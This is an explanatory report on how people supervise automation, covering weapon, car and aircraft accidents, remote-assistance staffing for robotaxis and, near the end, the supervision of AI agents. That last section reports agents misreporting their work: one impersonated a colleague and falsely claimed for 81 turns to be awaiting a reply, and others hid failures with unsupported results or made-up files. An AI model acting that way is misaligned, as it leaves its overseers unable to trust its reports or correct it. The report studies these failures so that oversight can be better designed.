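The conundrum is a particular problem for systems that are good but not yet good enough to work alone. Endsley's 2018 presentation includes figures from 2017 road tests in California, where Waymo's self-driving cars averaged 5,596 miles between disengagements, the occasions when the automation stopped driving or the test driver took over. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would have to take over about twice a year, so the car would still need a driver, but the driver would get too little practice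 at taking over.

More reliable automation can still be safer overall. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its supervisor rescues it 90 times, leaving ten accidents. Engineers cut the failures to ten a year, but the supervisor, now less prepared, rescues it only five times. Accidents fall to five a year. An engineer who assumed that the supervisor would still succeed 90 per cent of the time would have predicted only one.

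## What do accidents under human supervision show?

Participants in an experiment know they are in one, and nobody dies if they miss a fault. Accident investigators study people whose job was to supervise machines, often after many uneventful hours. Investigators can usually time the machine's actions to within a fraction of a second, but they are less certain what the supervisor was thinking. Four well-documented cases involve different kinds of machine. Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. In 2008, flight computers twice pitched Qantas flight 72 nose-down, and the crew recovered. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

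### Which of them were at level 9?

The Uber car and the Patriot system in its automatic mode come close to level 9, while airliners are further from it.

Kaber's *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, written for NASA, classifies the automatic flight modes of the MD-11, a long-haul jet. His team sorted the flight control functions into monitoring, planning, deciding and acting. They then worked out who performed each function in each mode, and used this to match the mode to a level on the Endsley and Kaber scale. Most modes ranked low, and many only helped pilots carry out actions they had already chosen.

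In a follow-up report, Kaber likened the modes that control speed, heading and altitude to batch processing (level 3), and likened programming a flight plan to decision support (level 5). The real aircraft had nothing like level 9, so the team had to imagine an expert system that would draw up flight plans, check them for safety and efficiency, and choose one. They built it into a simulator to study it.

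The classification covers only one aircraft type and depends on the researchers' judgement. But both aviation cases involved the Airbus A330, whose autopilot also follows a route and altitude that the pilots select. These cases are therefore better evidence about takeover than about level 9. One A330 function does rank higher than the autopilot, because the flight computers can override the pilot to prevent a stall.

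| Case | What the machine was doing | Nearest level | Time for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | Identifying a target for the crew to fire at | 7, if the crew made the decision | About 1 minute |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Choosing a target and firing at it | 9 | The missile's flight time |
| Uber test car | Driving a mapped route | 9 | 2 to 4 seconds |
| Air France 447 | Following the pilots' settings, then switching itself off | 3, then 1 | About 1 minute before the stall |
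| Qantas 72 | Guarding against a stall while the captain flew by hand | 10, for that function only | Almost none before the first dive |

### Patriot and the two friendly aircraft

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on it for decades, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

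The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and a radar track is much easier to misread. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed that instruction after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot batteries engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step of an engagement.

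Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The display showed it heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met those criteria.

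The crew had about a minute to decide. They checked for the coded signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without warning its pilots. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification check. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew fired with little information they could have used to question the computer's output.

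The crew had followed their rules. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Hawley links both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. If that means a person had to authorise the shot, the system was operating below level 9, and the accident was closer to a case of automation bias.

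The second shootdown fits level 9 better. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so the automatic system could not fire until someone took a second look. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

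Because the launchers had been put on standby as a precaution, the order to make them ready was in effect the decision to fire, although it sounded like a preliminary step. The operator at the pumping station could make the same mistake. If she cuts the power to the spare pumps to stop the computer from starting them, and later restores it just to have them available, the computer may start them immediately.

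Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, which is a case of mode confusion. An Army board recommended that the officer be formally reprimanded for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers that unfair because he thinks the board judged with hindsight and the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

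The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the war and found three main shortcomings. The system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries shared too little information with the rest of the air defence network. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

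These figures show the same base-rate problem as the signal detection example. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but by Hawley's count they were also two of only 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. When friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles, a system needs an extremely low false alarm rate before its operators can safely trust it.

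The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That might have saved the F/A-18, but more control alone would not have saved the Tornado's crew. By the British account, the Patriot operators already had the power to decide but lacked information and training in when to doubt the computer. The Board also judged that Patriot had destroyed at least eight of the nine missiles it engaged, and probably the ninth. More human control might have slowed decisions and let some of those missiles through.

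### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system. On mapped routes, the system steered, changed lanes, overtook and stopped at traffic lights. The operator in the driver's seat had to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and take over in an emergency.

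The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Accelerates to about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
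| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle outside its path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside its path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path, recognises an emergency and delays braking | Still looking down |
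| About 1 | Continues to delay | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Steers left at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The driving system never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings, and the operators told investigators that they happened.

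Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the car gave no warning when the delay began. If braking within a set limit could still prevent a crash after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert, slow gradually and leave the emergency to the operator. The design therefore relied on the operator most in the emergencies that left the least time to react. In this crash, it alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact.

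Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The car would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham, a British research centre, replicated the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed sharply.

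The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Investigators found that the operator had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian from 5.6 seconds before impact and that the street lights were bright enough, although the pedestrian appears on the car's video only in the last two seconds. However, drivers tend not to look beyond their lane on a bend, and the car did not reach the straight until 3.9 seconds before impact. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake hard within 1.9 seconds of that point.

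The average takeover time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled was 2.72 seconds, so even an attentive operator might not have stopped completely, but she may not have needed to. In Volvo's simulation, automatic braking began only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, yet the collision was usually avoidable because a slower car gave the pedestrian time to walk clear. The NTSB's conclusion therefore seems reasonable, although it is less certain that an attentive operator would have stopped completely than that she would have made the collision less severe.

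The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no such use.

About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the driving system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She failed when she had to notice a hazard without an alert. This is only one case, but it matches the laboratory evidence that people handle announced failures much better than unannounced ones.

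The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators badly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had a camera pointing at each operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. When it did, usually after someone had reported a colleague, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in about ten months. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in the car. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there as further contributing factors.

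The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency, which is only partly convincing. The streaming began before the car reached a public road, so she did not drift into it after a dull half-hour of monitoring. But she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and Uber had never disciplined her, so she may have learned from experience that looking away was safe.

Arizona prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was the only person convicted, although the NTSB had also found failings at Uber and in Arizona's oversight.

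### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France 447 had a clear signal that they needed to take over. On 1 June 2009, their A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with the autopilot following their settings. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and then the automatic thrust control disconnected too. The captain was on a rest break, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet.

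France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the co-pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up. In about a minute, the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, and the pilots could still see their altitude and the angle of the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew did not regain control. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

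The crew detected the failure immediately, but the BEA concluded that they had probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. Neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in handling that problem or in flying by hand. In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, pilots also noticed that their airspeed readings had failed but still came close to a stall.

The stall warning became misleading. The warning computer treated its input readings as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the airspeed rose and the warning started again. He may have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the problem. The cockpit also had no display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which would have shown the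 stall directly.

This was an elementary failure in Skraaning and Jamieson's terms, because the autopilot simply stopped. The crew still had to work out why and respond to the effects of their own first actions. Bainbridge had predicted this difficulty for operators who are out of practice. More than four minutes passed between the alarm and the impact, but the accident was easiest to prevent in the first minute, when the crew understood least.

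### Qantas 72

The crew of Qantas 72 also had false flight data, but their computers acted on it. On 7 October 2008, their A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes in its data. The autopilot disconnected, many warnings appeared on the screens, and the captain began flying manually. Two minutes later, the nose dropped sharply. The captain pulled back on his stick, and the aircraft levelled out after losing 650 feet. Less than three minutes later, it dived again and lost 400 feet.

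The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explained the cause in its 2011 report. The A330's flight computers automatically lower the nose if the angle between the wings and the oncoming air becomes dangerously high. To avoid reacting to false readings, they ignored a sudden spike and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when that period ended, they treated it as valid. The faulty unit happened to send spikes with this timing, so the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling.

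Although the captain was flying by hand, the automation could still override him. The dive began without his approval and before he could stop it. For this function, the aircraft was closer to level 10 than to level 9. The accident was also a systemic failure, because the flight computers worked as programmed but received false data.

The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia, about 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB praised their judgement. They saved the aircraft, but at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members were injured, mostly in the first dive. The pilots could limit the consequences of that dive by intervening quickly, but they could not prevent it.

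The two crews faced problems too different for a fair comparison of their skill. The Qantas captain could feel the aircraft diving and see the horizon, and pulling back was the natural response and the right one. The Air France crew were flying at night, and to recover from the stall they had to push the nose down while the aircraft was already falling. Qantas 72 also shows that a systemic failure is not always harder to handle than an elementary one, because its most dangerous effect was obvious even though the failure was difficult to diagnose.

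### The interventions that leave no report

Cases like these are a poor basis for estimating how often supervisors fail, because investigators mostly study accidents, and a successful intervention usually prevents the accident. Suppose automation fails 1,000 times a year across an industry. If supervisors prevent an accident in 990 of those cases, there will be ten accident reports. If they prevent one in only 500 cases, there will be 500 reports. The supervisor fails in every report either way, so you can't tell from the reports alone whether supervisors succeed 99 per cent of the time or 50 per cent.

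Despite this selection effect, accident reports are good evidence of how supervision can fail, such as through a misunderstood launcher setting or an alert that comes too late. They can't show how common each kind of failure is. For that, researchers also need records of cases where something went wrong and a person dealt with it.

For its investigation of Air France 447, the BEA examined 13 other cases in which crews of A330s and the closely related A340 had temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, and for which it had both flight data and crew reports. None of these crews lost control. Some had not recognised the problem as unreliable airspeed, so a crew could survive it without a correct diagnosis. The failure was therefore usually survivable, which the accident alone would not show. But 13 cases are too few to estimate the risk precisely, and crews whose problem passed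 quickly may never have reported it.

A similar comparison is possible for Qantas 72. In December 2008 an air data unit on another Qantas A330 developed the same fault. By then Airbus had told crews how to shut off a faulty unit. The pilots did so, and the aircraft did not dive. This may have prevented a dive, but nobody can be sure, because the ATSB knew of three occurrences of the fault and only the one on Qantas 72 caused a dive.

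In 2019, Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA made a much broader estimate for commercial aviation. According to an industry finding, pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five. Holbrook's team compared this with worldwide accident figures and calculated that pilots successfully manage about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident attributed to human error. The figure is a useful corrective to accident reports, but it doesn't measure how often pilots rescue failed automation, because many malfunctions are minor and would not have caused a crash.

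Data from self-driving cars are closer to level 9. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Across all its test locations, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In another, an operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented a head-on collision, but Uber still recorded the intervention as a crash.

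Uber's cars also recorded successful interventions. After taking over, an operator could use the control tablet to label the event as either a potentially hazardous situation or odd but harmless behaviour by the car. Analysts could simulate what the car would have done without the operator in the hazardous cases, then estimate how many crashes operators had prevented. A simple count of disengagements, such as the Waymo figures that Endsley used, can't provide this estimate because it also includes times when an operator took over early to be safe but the car would have handled the situation.

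Even a complete log of takeovers would miss hazards that nobody noticed and that happened to cause no harm. Video of the operator can reveal some of them. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Nobody was crossing in front of the car, so she had nothing to report.

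## How many systems can one person supervise?

The Uber operator supervised one car. When a system can run unaided for long periods, its owner has an obvious reason to assign several to each supervisor. Military drones have often needed more than one operator each, but *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes a growing effort to have one operator control many drones.

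### Neglect time and fan-out

Fan-out is the number of systems one person can supervise at once without neglecting any of them. Olsen and Goodrich worked it out for robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, but the reasoning applies equally to pumping stations or software agents. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a system runs acceptably unattended, and interaction time, which is how long a person must then spend on it before leaving it again.

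Suppose a robot has a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute. After dealing with it, the operator has 10 minutes before it needs her again, which is enough for ten other robots at a minute each. With the first robot, that makes 11:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Each robot therefore needs her attention for one minute in every 11, or about 9 per cent of the time. Designers can raise fan-out by making the robot more autonomous or easier to instruct. Doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes gives a fan-out of 21, and so does halving the interaction time to 30 seconds. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the term "neglect tolerance" in analysing how autonomy and interface design together determine how much time a person has for other robots.

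Neglect time depends on the conditions as well as the machine. The pumping station may run for days without attention in dry weather but need a check every few minutes in a storm. A company that calculated fan-out from dry weather would have far too few operators during a storm.

Interaction time is harder to measure than it looks, because much of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how many robots a person could operate and how long each robot stayed active, then calculated the effort each interaction must have taken. If each robot stays active for 10 minutes and a person can keep only five of them going, each interaction must take two minutes of her time, even if she touches the controls for only one.

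### Waiting time

The formula assumes that a robot gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time it spends waiting. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because she has not noticed that it needs her, or because she must first work out what it has been doing. Adding this time to the interaction time gives:

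fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 10 minutes of neglect, 1 minute of interaction and 1 minute of waiting, fan-out falls from 11 to 6.

The fan-out formula treats both kinds of waiting alike, although they affect the operator differently. She loses the time she spends catching up on what a drone has been doing, but while a drone waits in the queue she is helping another one, so the lower fan-out reflects the drone's idle time more than any loss of hers. Waiting time also grows with the number of drones, since each extra one lengthens the queue for the rest, so a planner can't use waiting times measured with two drones to predict what will happen with 20.

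In a simulation of identical drones flying independently, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting time cut predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness. Under management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator objects, as at level 9, predicted capacity was still 36 per cent lower than with no waiting. The drones carry on without the operator, which should remove most of the queueing, but operators took time to realise that a drone needed attention.

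A 36 per cent cut would reduce a predicted fan-out of 11 drones to seven, and a 67 per cent cut would reduce it to three or four. But these numbers are calculated, and an operator given seven drones might not cope.

### How many is too many?

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that flew themselves. Participants had to redirect missiles to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had lower situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain compared this result with studies of air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

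They also proposed a limit based on how busy the operator is. Performance fell markedly when participants were occupied for more than about 70 per cent of the time. This is a more useful guide than the number of missiles, because an operator could be 70 per cent busy with four demanding drones or with 40 undemanding ones. The threshold came from one simulation, though, and may differ for other jobs.

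Automation that demands less attention does not necessarily let a person handle more drones well. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) reports an experiment in which 12 people handled one, two or four simulated drones. They controlled the drones by hand, approved the automation's proposals, or let it act unless they objected. Approving proposals had clear performance advantages over the other two methods. The result is only suggestive with so few participants, but it gives designers reason to test level 9 before using it to justify giving each person more drones.

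### When every system needs help at once

Fan-out is an average, so it doesn't show what happens when requests arrive together. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis, each needs one minute of help every two hours. That comes to about 8.3 requests a minute, which would keep a staff of 12 busy 69 per cent of the time on average, just within the limit that Cummings and Guerlain proposed.

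If the cars run into trouble independently, they will rarely have to wait for one of the 12 staff. Queueing theory gives an average wait of about three seconds, assuming that requests arrive at random and take varying times that average about a minute. If all 1,000 cars need help at once, the queue takes about 83 minutes to clear and the average wait is about 42 minutes.

| Staff on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait on an ordinary day | Time to clear 1,000 simultaneous requests |
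|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93% | 68 seconds | 111 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 18 seconds | 100 minutes |
| 12 | 69% | 3 seconds | 83 minutes |
| 200 | 4% | Almost none | 5 minutes |

Going from 9 staff to 12 nearly eliminates the ordinary wait but makes little difference to the emergency queue. Clearing that queue in five minutes would take 200 staff, who would have almost nothing to do on any other day. A company that plans from its usual response times could therefore believe it has plenty of staff until something affects the whole fleet.

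Even the 83-minute estimate is too low, because it counts each car as needing help only once. During a city-wide power cut, a car that gets past one dead traffic light soon meets another. If the neglect time falls from 119 minutes to five, fan-out falls from 120 cars per person to six, and the 12 staff can keep up with only 72 cars. The other 928 have to wait, and the queue doesn't clear until the power returns or the company takes cars off the road.

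### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ people to assist the vehicles remotely. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies about this practice. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, but they revealed more about what the staff may do.

At most of the companies, staff can only advise. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the senator that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and that a lorry that gets no answer should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. At Motional, the car may propose a plan for a remote worker to approve or replace. Tesla, by contrast, lets its staff take direct control as a last resort when a car is stationary or barely moving, and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

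Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, wrote that its staff answer questions from the cars and suggest paths, which the car can reject. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. On average, the car gets an answer within "a matter of seconds", and the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. Waymo did not give a worst-case response time.

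Waymo (2026) also disclosed that it had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time. That is about 43 vehicles per person, although some vehicles will be parked or charging. Waymo treats its actual operating ratio as confidential.

The published figures give a rough upper limit on how much help Waymo's cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and the cars complete more than 400,000 trips in that time. Staff who were never idle could therefore spend an average of no more than about 1.8 minutes on each trip. The true figure must be lower, since people who answer within seconds can't be busy all the time. Nobody is secretly driving these cars remotely, but the figures can't show whether a typical trip needs a minute of help or none.

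### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that the checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

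According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's public utilities regulator, some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number and answers began to take longer. Some cars stayed at dark junctions, waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back.

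Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to fetch it after the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

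Few of the waiting cars caused serious harm, but according to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also had a queue. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the line 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold. The power cut had increased demand on both groups of Waymo staff at the same time.

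Stanford CIS, a technology law centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each request separately can't easily do this. The fan-out formula doesn't account for such blocking, because it assumes that a delay to one vehicle doesn't create work with another.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stoppages an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed (Fortune, 2025). The timeline partly supports him, since the cars coped with most dark signals and nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. But the software also determined when the cars requested confirmation, and a rule that suited a small fleet produced too many requests once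 the fleet was large.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask less often. Both changes address the cause of this surge. A Waymo manager told city supervisors that the company forecasts demand and can add remote staff to match, but its representatives didn't say how many it had hired, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. Forecasts can help the company prepare for busy evenings but not for an event that nobody expects. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available. That works faster than hiring, provided the cars can get off the road without help.

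Missy Cummings, who had studied waiting time in drone control nearly two decades earlier, took the San Francisco power cut as evidence that governments should regulate remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

### Answering requests and watching for faults

Waymo's remote staff wait for a request from a car, answer it and return to a pool. The company stressed in its letter to the senator that they do not passively monitor vehicles to spot when one needs help, so they are not supervisors in the level 9 sense. Tesla's staff likewise connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it. The ratio of 43 vehicles per person therefore measures how many cars one person can respond to, and one person could not watch that many for faults.

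The number of systems a person can supervise by answering requests depends on how often the requests come. If she has to watch for faults herself, the number depends on how quickly a fault can cause harm, however rare faults are. The pumping station operator has to check for a stuck sensor every 15 minutes to be sure of preventing a flood. If each check took 30 seconds, she could watch 30 stations, but only if she did nothing else and never found a fault. The attentive driver in the stationary lorry example had only half a second to spare, so she could not have watched another car as well.

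One person can answer roughly twice as many cars if each car sends half as many requests. Making unnoticed faults half as common does not let that person watch any more cars, because each fault still develops just as fast.

The website Human Progress argues that if 70 people can cover 3,000 vehicles, the cars must be handling the vast majority of situations alone. It contrasts this with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since relaxed. The ratio does suggest that the cars make few requests for help, but it can't show how well they drive, because a car that fails to recognise its own mistakes, like the Uber car in Tempe, also makes few requests.

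Even when a system asks a person for help, the answer may be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Crash records are better evidence than staffing ratios of how well the cars drive. Waymo told the senator that, over 127 million miles, its cars had been in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is the company's own, but it includes crashes in which the car never asked anyone for help.

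## Can people supervise AI agents?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out many steps toward a goal, with tools such as programs, web browsers or a company's databases. Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers, so most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from software work.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why the log of the pumping station's inflow meter has gaps. The agent reads the logging program, considers several causes, settles on one, rewrites part of the program, runs the tests and reports that the log is now complete. It has generated the options, selected one and carried it out. The engineer could follow its steps on her screen and stop it at any point, so she is supervising at level 9.

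The level of automation depends on the user's settings as much as on the agent. If the agent needs her approval before every command, it is closest to level 7, where the person selects from options the computer has drawn up, although she usually gets a single option to accept or refuse. If she lets the agent run overnight and reads its report in the morning, it works at level 10 until she comes back.

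### How an agent differs from a plant

The pumping station has one job, and its operator knows roughly what each reading should be. An agent's task changes with each request, so the engineer has no normal reading to compare its behaviour with. She may discover part of what she wanted only when the agent does something else. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 interruptions by users of Claude Code, the coding agent that the AI company sells. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and in 5 per cent of cases they wanted to change the requirements midway.

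Plant operators can also learn a list of known faults, such as stuck sensors and worn pumps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can write a complete list of faults for an agent, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give an example from a simulated company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

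They also examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered 18 per cent of the way through a run, and the symptom typically appeared after another 67 per cent. In a one-hour run, that gap would be about 40 minutes. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. A human supervisor might have acted on it, as the pumping station operator could have used the inflow meter, but the supervisor would have had to find it in a long record.

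Stopping a faulty agent may not be enough either. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have sufficed in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again, so a supervisor would have had to correct it. An AI model labelled the runs. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures do not show how often agents fail.

Agents can also produce text faster than people can read it. If an agent produces 1,500 words of plans, code and test results a minute and the engineer reads 250, a ten-minute run takes her an hour to read. Many users also run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. Even if they had done nothing but watch, each person would have had about three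 agents to follow.

Finally, an agent's account of its own work may be wrong. The agent in the pumping station example could have filled the gaps in the log with invented readings. Its report that the log is complete would then be true only in the sense that no entries were missing, and the tests might pass. Unlike a stuck sensor, an agent can also give the supervisor a convincing explanation for a false number. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents hid failures by presenting unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones or making up files.

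### Approving, watching and reviewing

A supervisor can approve each step, watch the agent work and interrupt it if needed, or review the finished work. Many people combine these, for example by approving the plan, glancing at the screen while the agent works and checking the result.

| Method | If the person does nothing | What she can still prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | The agent waits | The step itself | Too many requests |
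| Watching and interrupting | The agent carries on | The steps that follow | The agent's speed |
| Reviewing finished work | The result waits, if release needs her approval | Use of the result, but not what the agent did on the way | Too much material |

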